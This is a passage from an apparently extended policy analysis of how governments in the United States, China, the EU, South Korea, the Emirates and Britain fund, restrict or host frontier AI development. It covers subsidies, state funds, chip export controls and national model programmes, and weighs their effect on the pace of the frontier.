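The government can also stop a company from selling a finished model. In June 2026 it let Anthropic give companies and federal agencies access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, after blocking it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that suitable safeguards were in place, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). The block delayed diffusion but did not lower frontier AI capability, because the model already existed. A longer block would have cut into the revenue that pays for the next model.

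The federal government can thus slow a leading AI developer much more easily than it can speed one up. A single Commerce Department decision could delay one of the world's most capable models, while all direct federal spending on AI could bring progress forward by a few days at most.

### How fast AI advances without a subsidy

Frontier AI progress sped up before Genesis or the Pentagon contracts existed. Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast since September 2024, when OpenAI, a private company, released the first reasoning models.

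Later federal money has been too small to explain much of the progress since. Genesis made its first awards in July 2026, mainly to scientists in other fields. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most two days of the company's current compute spending. Older public support may have contributed indirectly, for example by training some of the researchers.

Progress could speed up again if AI takes over more of the research at the leading companies. By the earlier formula, a given subsidy would then bring forward any particular level of capability by fewer months. Each of those months would contain more progress, so the gain in capability would be about the same.

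Some people instead expect an early push to grow by itself, because better models speed up the research that produces still better models. If the pace of progress depends only on how good a developer's current models are, the developer's advantage in capability does widen as progress accelerates, but its lead in time stays the same. A developer that reaches today's level one month early will reach every later level one month early too. To gain more time than that, the government would have to keep adding resources.

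### How much influence Washington has

The best case for federal influence is that only the government can open federal land, overrule some of the obstacles to new power lines, or decide which countries may buy advanced chips. It also uses its control over chip sales against China, most recently in a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). In an emergency it could pool private compute, as Berg and Ho imagined, which would do far more than any current programme. Supporters can also point to the small public grants that kept neural network research going when companies had lost interest.

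These arguments are sound, but they describe what the federal government could do or did long ago. Its current spending mostly pays for AI in science, chip factories and sales abroad, which can all be worthwhile without making the next frontier model arrive sooner. Power is the exception, because if grid connections come to hold up a large share of new data centres, federal action on them could bring frontier models forward by months.

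In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against government equity stakes in AI companies, which he treats as a "soft" form of nationalisation. He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work by trying many of them, whereas a government that part-owns AI companies has to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He would rather address AI's risks and profits through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

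Subsidies to Chinese listed companies often went to the less productive ones, which supports his worry about how officials choose. South Korea's heavy industry drive suggests that officials do not always choose badly. His argument is about ownership and control, so it says little against faster permits for every builder or grants for basic research, which increase the number of ideas that people try.

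The conflict of interest is greatest when the government owns part of one developer and regulates them all. If the government held a 5% stake in OpenAI while also deciding whether Anthropic could release its next model, delaying Anthropic would make the government's shares more valuable. Even if officials decided fairly every time, Anthropic and its investors would have to plan for the possibility of unfair decisions.

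## China: state funds, compute subsidies and the effect of chip controls

China is the only country besides the United States whose developers come close to the AI frontier. Its government backs the industry far more openly than Washington does, but American limits on chips have restricted its developers' resources since 2022.

### What Beijing says it wants

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. It promised to "build China's first-mover advantage" and to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

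Officials have since written more about using AI than about leading in it. In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus plan, which aims for 70% "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan mentions neither competition nor the United States, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in American Affairs. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing calls for three to five general industrial models in factories and 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.

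The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than 50 times, almost five times as often as the previous plan. It directs officials to carry out AI Plus in full and to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". It also calls for faster breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, so Beijing is still pursuing frontier AI.

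The American Affairs essay argues that Beijing has not settled on one theory of AI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese model developers, hope to reach human-level AI by training ever larger models. Other Chinese researchers expect human-level AI to come from robots that learn in the physical world. Perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is like electricity, and that most of the benefits go to the people who find uses for it.

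If that view is right, Beijing can meet its own goals without ever having the world's best model. But a shortage of advanced chips also gives China good reason to prefer competing on adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers to both shortages in the industry and the government's policy focus.

### Funds and vouchers

Much of the public money passes through government guidance funds, which are state venture funds. Beraja and colleagues found that these funds had invested $184 billion in AI firms by 2023.

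China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and the fund's third phase raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. In January 2025 the third phase put 60 billion yuan of that into a new national AI fund. Provinces that want money from the AI fund usually have to commit some of their own, so local officials compete to attract it.

The AI fund has been slow to spend. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a Chinese trade column comparing three state funds, found about 16 investments after 21 months. Registries and news reports showed about 5.4 billion yuan invested, under 10% of the fund's total. The true figure may be higher, because the fund has never published a list of its investments.

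The China Internet Investment Fund, an older state fund in the same comparison, invested earlier. In 2018 it led a 600 million yuan funding round for the speech recognition company Unisound, seven years before the company went public. It invested in the robot maker Unitree in 2022. Of its roughly 36 AI companies, 13 make chips or supply computing power and six develop large models, not including DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

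Since the national planning agency encouraged the idea in late 2023, many Chinese cities have issued compute vouchers, which refund part of what a company pays to rent computing power. Beijing refunds up to 30% of the cost of foreign chips and 40% for Chinese ones. Shenzhen has offered up to 50% and Hangzhou up to 60%, while Shanghai covers up to 80% of training fees.

Beijing's higher subsidy rate for Chinese hardware works like a small tariff on foreign chips. On a bill of 100 yuan, a company pays 70 if it rents Nvidia chips and 60 if it rents Huawei chips. Renting Chinese chips therefore saves money as long as the same work costs less than about 17% more on them before the subsidy.

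Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou's largest reach $1.1 million. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 implies that Anthropic spends $1.1 million on compute about every 15 minutes. These vouchers can help a startup adapt an existing model, but they cannot pay for a frontier training run. Hangzhou's cash rewards also favour diffusion. The city pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

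| Source of money | Sum | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | Chip factories and equipment |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan over 13 years | Shares in AI firms |
| Hangzhou compute vouchers | 10 billion yuan over four years | Refunds on rented compute |
| Alibaba's plan of February 2025 | 380 billion yuan over three years | AI and cloud data centres |
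| DeepSeek's second funding round | About 105.5 billion yuan | Compute, training and staff |

China's national AI fund is worth about $9 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for one quarter. Alibaba alone planned to spend about 27 times as much per year as the fund would if it spread its money evenly over its life. The state-owned Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan for the AI supply chain, far more than the fund, but banks mostly lend, and developers have to repay loans.

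### Where the leading developers came from

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, relied on the fund's money and long rejected outside capital, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous in early 2025, and a preview of V4 in April 2026, before it received any money from outside investors.

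Moonshot followed the usual path of a Silicon Valley startup. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025 the investment firm IDG Capital led a $500 million round that valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion, TechNode (2025) reported. Yang said the money would buy more chips to train K3, the company's next big model.

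Alibaba funded its Qwen models with money from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. Three of China's strongest developers were thus built with private money.

Zhipu is a partial exception. It began in a laboratory at Tsinghua, a public university, and several city governments' funds invested in it during 2025. Its GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in June 2026. Zhipu also had large private backers, so it is hard to say how much the public money mattered. But its case shows that state investors sometimes pick a strong developer before it does its best work.

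### State money arrives in 2026

State investors bought into Moonshot and DeepSeek only after both had become famous. In May 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that a Beijing city AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and the state telecom company China Mobile had become Moonshot shareholders. It described this as China's "national team" consolidating around a few champions. By then, Moonshot's earlier models had attracted developers in Silicon Valley.

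Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. KrASIA, citing Bloomberg, reported that the national AI fund was among the lead investors in the company's funding round, which closed later that month. The round raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. The same sum invested in December would have bought a stake about eight times as large.

The national AI fund also joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July that registry records gave the fund about 0.28% of the company. The stake cost about 980 million yuan, 2% of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private companies, invested much more. The fund's largest known purchase is a 1.4 billion yuan stake in Kling, the app company Kuaishou's video-generating model, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund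 with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).

DeepSeek's second round, in October, was larger and had more state involvement. It raised nearly $16 billion from leading technology investors and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists China Mobile's share as about 7.7%, which would be around 8 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL were again the largest investors, with about 9.6% each.

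This public money probably did not increase the total these companies raised. Moonshot was seeking $1 to 2 billion in July and raised $3.5 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a Bloomberg story. DeepSeek raised its funding target twice, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). If private investors would have bought the shares that China Mobile took, its 8 billion yuan added nothing to DeepSeek's budget. A state shareholder might still bring customers, access to data centres or political protection. It also gives the government more influence over companies it now considers strategic.

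*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate about how to balance risk and innovation now that state investors have become so important to Chinese venture funding. A fund that waits for proof before investing avoids embarrassment, but unproven developers need its money most.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four months on public tests, and by more on private ones. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model with the same score on Epoch's index. Since 2023 this lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

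The lower current figure comes from open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Their gap is wider on private tests, at eight to ten months, which may mean that Chinese developers are tuning their models to well-known tests.

K3, for example, came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not match them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so some American model had reached K3's level at least five weeks before K3. The gap may be longer, because an older American model may already have been as good. The method also misses models that American companies have finished but not released, which makes the gap look shorter than it is.

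Some of this progress may depend on American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and of using restricted Nvidia chips for K3. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If the distillation accusation is right, Moonshot could stay close behind the frontier this way but would struggle to pass it.

### What the United States restricted

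American chip controls also test the earlier formula because, unlike subsidies, they reduce Chinese developers' access to compute. If compute matters as much as the formula assumes, the controls should slow those developers down.

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it. The United States restricted sales of the H800 in October 2023 and of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

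In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with US export rules, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in another country. But since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for the advanced chips they use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

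### What the controls did

China's largest data centres are short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of power, so the main obstacle is chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

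A capacity of 7% means that Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large. If the compute used in training grows fivefold a year, a 14-fold difference equals about 20 months of growth. Yet Chinese models are only four to ten months behind, depending on the test. Several things could explain the smaller lag. Chinese developers have rented chips abroad, own Nvidia chips, and have found ways to train with less compute. They also know from American releases which approaches work, so they need fewer failed experiments.

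Moonshot's experience in July suggests that chips were scarcer than money. Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* reports that demand nearly reached the company's computing capacity within 48 hours of K3's release, and that on 19 July Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions to protect service for existing customers. That same month, investors were offering it more money than it had asked for. Moonshot then arranged to use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips owned by Alibaba, according to Phoenix's *月之暗面"金主"再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

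Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed, and after two years it would be about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. By comparison, all direct American federal spending on AI brings the frontier forward by days.

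This forecast depends on complete loss of access, which may not happen, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to make them sound harmful. But the forecast is specific and fits what happened to K3's subscriptions.

Chinese developers did not fall further behind as the controls tightened. This doesn't mean the controls failed, because nobody knows how far those developers would have got with unlimited chips. The controls may have kept them four months behind when they would otherwise have drawn level. The November rule will provide more evidence, since it closes the route that some Chinese developers relied on most.

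The controls may also have sped up frontier AI, though probably only slightly. As long as packaging and memory limit production, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to another buyer, probably an American one. This helps the leading developers, whereas most Chinese subsidies help developers that are behind.

### Did the controls create a Chinese chip industry?

China wanted to build its own chips long before the controls. It started its chip fund in 2014 and Made in China 2025 a year later. Critics who say the controls pushed China to build its own chips are therefore clearly wrong about the timing. They also predict that the controls will end in the loss of America's main advantage.

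The controls forced some Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips to buy Huawei's. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how the government added procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. The American ban and Chinese protection have therefore both shielded Huawei from its strongest competitor while it learns. Chinese solar firms received similar early help, but they could buy the machines they needed abroad. The controls keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China, so Huawei cannot easily turn money and orders into more chips.

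Private investment in Chinese AI has also surged. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, attributes this to American pressure. Pressure may have contributed, but DeepSeek and Moonshot had also just shown that they could compete, which would attract investors in any country.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips shows progress in running models. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data without interruption for weeks. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, had problems and gone back to Nvidia chips.

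On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Huawei said it had reproduced the model's training on its own systems. Alibaba said a group of 64 of its own chips could run the model. Both companies sell the hardware they are describing, and reproducing a training procedure is a much smaller achievement than carrying out the original run. Still, neither company could have made such a claim about a model of that size a year earlier.

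Chips that only run models can still speed up training. Suppose a developer has 100 Nvidia chips and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 to train. If Huawei chips handle half of the serving, the developer can train on 70 Nvidia chips, 75% more than before. By the earlier formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year, that increase equals about four months of growth. So Chinese support for domestic chips could shorten the lag even if nobody trains a leading model on them.

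### The case that the state built the base

Yu explains Chinese policy through the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. On this view, DeepSeek's accounts are the wrong place to look for state money, because the state's contribution came earlier and reached every developer.

Chinese officials plan wind, solar and nuclear plants together with data centres, and Yu puts the country's energy capacity at twice that of the United States. A national programme that began in 2022 set up eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, many of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, and linked them to the coastal cities, so a startup in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek is reportedly building its own large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in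 new funding round* (2026).

Trained engineers are probably the most important part of the state's contribution. According to Yu, half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, and the government has directed university places and funding towards computing and engineering for years. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which is public and supplies much of Hangzhou's AI talent. Without the university, High-Flyer would have had fewer people to hire.

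The argument is strongest for engineers and weaker for electricity, because a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back much more than a shortage of electricity does. Surplus electricity has therefore done little for their best models so far. But many of the China-born researchers work in the United States, where they advance American models. A good university system also supports every industry, so only part of it counts as industrial policy.

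### The case that private firms succeeded despite the policy

Others attribute this progress mainly to private firms. The state spent heavily for a decade, but its funds were not early backers of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two startups that surprised the world in 2025 and 2026. Studies of listed companies found that subsidies often went to the less productive ones. The national AI fund's publicly known investments total less than a tenth of its money, and it bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot after their success had made those shares expensive.

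This account explains the timing well, but "despite" is too strong. Subsidies for weak firms waste money, but they would have held DeepSeek back only if they had diverted staff or chips that it needed, and there is little evidence of that. The account also fits poorly with Zhipu, and with Chinese chipmakers, which the chip fund and the China Internet Investment Fund backed early. Private investors had little reason to finance a rival to Nvidia while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's chips.

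Both views accept that public money did most in universities, transmission lines and chipmaking, where private investors would not pay, and least in model development, where private money was available. They differ mainly on how much this groundwork mattered. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips it bought itself, so it might have managed with fewer subsidised data centres, but it could hardly have built its models without Chinese-trained engineers.

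Neither view implies that the state advanced the world's frontier. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. A Chinese developer could still have advanced the frontier by publishing a method that American companies adopted, and DeepSeek published how it trained R1. If that happened, the state's contribution was educating the researchers, and a hedge fund paid for the research.

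## The European Union and other governments backing their own models

No developer outside the United States and China is close to the AI frontier, but other governments still spend on AI for several reasons. Many want independence from foreign suppliers, so that no other country can cut off a service their hospitals or armies rely on. Some want models that work well in their own language and in public offices. A few also say they want to reach the frontier. A programme can meet one of these aims without advancing another. For example, a hospital may do well with a model that is a year behind the best American one.

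### Public supercomputers and AI Factories

The European Union buys computing power through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which it runs with participating countries. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, is in Jülich, Germany, and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In November 2026 it ranked fifth in the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

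The ranking overstates how public machines compare with private ones, because it includes only systems whose owners submit results, and AI companies mostly do not. Colossus, the private machine that led Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, about eight times as many as JUPITER.

EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories, centres attached to its supercomputers that give companies and researchers computing time and expert help. The EU put close to €1 billion into the call that selected them, and member states were to add the same amount, according to EUbusiness. The factories offer free support to small firms and startups, which is a sensible way to spread AI but unlikely to speed up frontier development.

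### Seven gigafactories that nobody has built yet

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. It set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. When the Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026, it expected €30 billion for up to seven sites, with as much as €10 billion of that from the EU and member states.

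The EU has committed far less than that. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European digital policy group Open Future, puts the firm commitment at €1 billion, which participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have not yet adopted. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the terms for each site. The chip numbers below are based on the assumption that the tender measures new sites against JUPITER, an existing AI Factory.

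| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Chips per site, first phase | at least 24,000 | up to 48,000 |
| Chips per site, second phase | at least 72,000 | at least 96,000 |

Press coverage of the launch, including *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), reported that every site would have at least 100,000 chips. But under these terms, only the larger sites have to come close to that number, and only in the second phase, for which the EU has no budget yet.

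The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site opens, rather than pay for construction, and the builders use that promise to raise private finance. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To earn the full €1 billion, a larger site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, and a smaller one about €2.9 billion to earn €500 million. Seven such sites would spend about €29 billion, close to the total the Commission advertises. If member states only match the EU, public purchases would cover about a third of the equipment cost, and the builder would have to find customers for the rest.

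Like the vaccine orders of Operation Warp Speed, these promises make a difference only if companies would not take the risk on their own. For European data centres, that depends on who the other customers are. Open Future points out that the tender lets global cloud companies serve as anchor customers, and that their services need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new European data centre space. If one of them fills a gigafactory, public money may have paid for capacity that the company would have rented somewhere in Europe anyway.

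Before investors saw the terms, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest from companies that said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*. By 22 October 2026 it had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days, so the absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported a second extension, which gives bidders for the larger sites until 30 December. That extension is stronger evidence of a lack of interest. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they would have up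 to 18 months to start operating.

Private companies will have advanced further by then. A larger site in its second phase would have about half as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025, although each chip would be much more powerful. The whole €30 billion equals about two and a half weeks of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. If all seven sites reach full size and each chip does the work of five H100s, they would add about 3% to the 90 million H100-equivalents that the world is on course to have at the end of 2027. By the earlier formula, that would bring the frontier forward by less than two weeks, even if none of the chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer. The sites must also serve startups, universities and public offices, so no single developer is likely to get enough of the chips to reach the frontier.

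### The Chips Act and its target

The EU also tried to make more of its own chips. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, with an estimated €86 billion of investment, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*. In *Key facts and findings* (2025), the European Court of Auditors calls the target "overly ambitious" and the act "highly unlikely" to reach it. The auditors add that the Commission has limited powers and money in this area, and that most of the work falls to member states and private investors.

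The Commission itself forecasts that Europe's share of the world market will rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, EUbusiness reported. If the world market doubles over that period, the forecast implies that European production would more than double, but production would have to quadruple for Europe's share to double. The auditors also warned that the money was concentrated in a few very large projects, so one cancellation could hurt the whole industry. In July 2025 Intel cancelled the biggest of them, a factory in Magdeburg for which the German government had offered almost €10 billion.

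Even meeting the target would have done little for AI. The European Parliament Research briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026) criticises the original act for focusing on factories and neglecting advanced design and packaging, although packaging is a bottleneck for AI chips. The Commission proposed a revised act on 3 June 2026, and in November the EU put €525 million into European chip designers, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). A new European design could reduce dependence on Nvidia, but for the most advanced chips its owner would still have to wait alongside other customers for capacity at TSMC's factories.

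### Mistral and two earlier European attempts

Mistral AI is the closest thing Europe has to a national champion in AI. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and American venture firms led its first large funding rounds. By September 2025 it had raised about €2.8 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML made the largest single contribution, €1.3 billion. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, invested a smaller amount.

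The state's in-kind support may have mattered more at the start. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for computing time. The public supercomputer helped a young developer, but Mistral also thanked a private cloud company and had already raised €105 million.

Mistral has succeeded as a supplier. European companies and ministries can run its models on their own machines, and the French armed forces have agreed to use them. But its models have fallen behind in capability. Korea's Motif 3 led all models from outside the United States and China in August 2026, so Mistral's best model must have scored lower. Mistral now hopes that industry will help it get more compute. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reported that Mistral and ASML agreed in December to work together on securing compute for advanced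 models, at a Paris meeting that Airbus, BMW, SAP and Siemens also attended.

European governments had tried to compete with American technology companies before. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a search engine for text, images and sound that politicians presented as a rival to Google. Germany left to run its own project, and France continued with €99 million of state aid, which the Commission approved in 2008. Quaero produced research on speech recognition and video search, but no search engine that the public used. Like the earlier Plan Calcul, it tried to match a product that a much richer company kept improving.

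Gaia-X, which Germany and France launched in 2019 and 2020, tried to make Europe more independent by writing common standards that would let customers move data between cloud providers and check where it was stored. The German car industry has built a data-sharing system on similar principles. But Gaia-X never became a European cloud, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the association that wrote the standards. The gigafactory programme does plan to build facilities, but it may also depend on American companies, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the chips.

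### South Korea's contest

South Korea has come closer to a frontier goal than any European programme. Its science ministry chose five teams for a national model competition in August 2025, and three of them remain: LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry dropped Naver and the AI arm of the games company NC in January 2026, and later dropped Motif, a late entrant. The two finalists, now due to be chosen in February 2027, will each get 1,000 chips for the rest of that year.

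No remaining team is near the ministry's target of 95% of the performance of the leading models. In August, Upstage, the best of the three, had only 79% of Motif's score, and Motif ranked only tenth in the world. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials have since conceded that the target became harder as global models advanced. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now talks about bringing the models closer to open-weight systems used worldwide and increasing AI use in industry and public offices.

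The contest has done better by that softer standard. Three teams have trained their own models from scratch, which few countries can match, and Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University credits the competition with advancing Korean technology. He also doubts that companies will choose a national model once a stronger one is available. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung admitted that being eliminated had stigmatized some companies.

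### The 4.7 trillion won project

The frontier AI project should begin in March 2027 and pools resources instead of having developers compete. The government may invest its 4.7 trillion won through a new company that brings the leading developers together. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion won is for training data. Nam reports that contest participants told the ministry they could not compete at the frontier without concentrating resources in this way.

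Korea's chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the budget presumably also covers servers, networks, buildings and electricity. With the matching money companies must provide, the project would have about $7 billion. DeepSeek raised more than twice that in its October funding round, and Moonshot's Alibaba cluster has about twice as many Nvidia chips as Korea plans to buy. Korea's chips will be newer, which may make up for the smaller number, but the project will not have more compute than the companies it wants to equal.

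Those companies are Chinese, because the project aims to rival the leading Chinese open models. Even complete success would therefore leave South Korea several months behind the American frontier. Catching up that far would be impressive, but it would not speed up frontier AI unless the Koreans also published an idea that the leaders lacked.

The target will also change. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and he wants the government to say what it aims to achieve and by when. If the first model takes a year to train and test, it will compete with the Chinese models of spring 2028, which nobody can specify now. The ministry's other stated purposes, national security and "major challenges facing humanity", are so broad that the ministry could claim success with almost any model.

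Pooling has an advantage because one training run on 10,000 chips can produce a stronger model than several runs on 1,000 each. But a single joint company has no domestic rivals, so pooling gives up the competition between firms that served Korea well in the 1970s. Foreign models could create competitive pressure instead, as long as Korean agencies remain free to buy them.

The 0.8 trillion won for data, about $590 million, may bring the surest return. Developers everywhere can collect English text, but nobody else has much reason to pay for large amounts of Korean material. The data would help with the language and public service aims even if the model never rivals the Chinese ones.

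### The Emirates and Britain

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 40B in May 2023. For a time it topped the best-known public ranking of open models, and the larger Falcon 180B did so again that September. Both were weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. The institute got near the front of the open models with a few thousand chips, but fell behind as Meta and then Chinese developers trained on far more. By August 2026 Falcon also ranked below Motif.

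The other approach is to host the leading developers. 김 describes Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi involving the local company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws about two kilowatts, the site could run 500,000 chips, as many as five of the EU's larger gigafactories combined. Of the programmes outside the United States and China, this is the most likely to speed up frontier AI, because it could give compute to a developer already at the frontier. As with the chips for Qatar, the gain depends on whether the same developers would otherwise have got that compute elsewhere. Hosting also gives the Emirates less independence than a working Falcon would have.

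Britain is spending less and focusing on its own market. In 2026 its government set up a £500 million fund that offers young AI companies investment, supercomputer time and help with recruiting. The government also plans to spend £180 million as an early customer of British AI firms. One of the first two contracts went to Doubleword, which has 18 months to make models cheaper to run on the national supercomputers. The aim is modest, and anyone will be able to check whether the cost of a given workload has fallen by mid-2028. If the cost halves, the same machines can serve twice as many users, which would spread AI without advancing the frontier.

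Some governments have decided not to develop frontier models. A Singaporean official told a Korean audience in November that his country was not a suitable place to develop them and preferred to attract foreign companies to test their products there. In October the Boston Consulting Group placed Singapore among seven leading countries on 33 AI indicators, alongside South Korea and Britain but not France, the home of Mistral. The indicators include how ready the economy is to use AI, so a country can do well on them without a strong model of its own.

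### How much independence the money buys

Governments can reasonably pay for independence, and benchmark scores are a poor way to judge its value. Like insurance, it looks like a waste until it is needed. In 2026, the Trump administration temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos, which showed that the US government can decide who uses a leading American model. A foreign ministry that relied on such a model would have had no say in the decision.

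But a national model removes only part of the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. Korea's contestants must train every component themselves, yet they use American chips made in Taiwan. The EU bars Chinese firms from its gigafactories and welcomes American, British, Japanese and Indian ones, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026). This protects Europe from one supplier while making it more dependent on another. Buying chips still gives more protection than renting access to a foreign model, because chips a country already owns would keep working for several years during a dispute.

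Critics of national models can also point to a cheaper policy. A government could download the best open-weight model and keep enough chips at home to run it. Nobody can switch off a copy on the government's own machines, and replacing it every few months costs almost nothing. The best open-weight models have scored higher than anything Korea or Mistral has built.

Supporters reply that the best open models are Chinese, and that a defence ministry may not trust a system it cannot fully inspect. They add that the Chinese developers could stop publishing at any time, and a country whose engineers had never trained a large model would then need years to learn. Both are good reasons to keep a capable team at home and train a decent model regularly. Neither requires matching the best Chinese models, which is the expensive part of the Korean plan.

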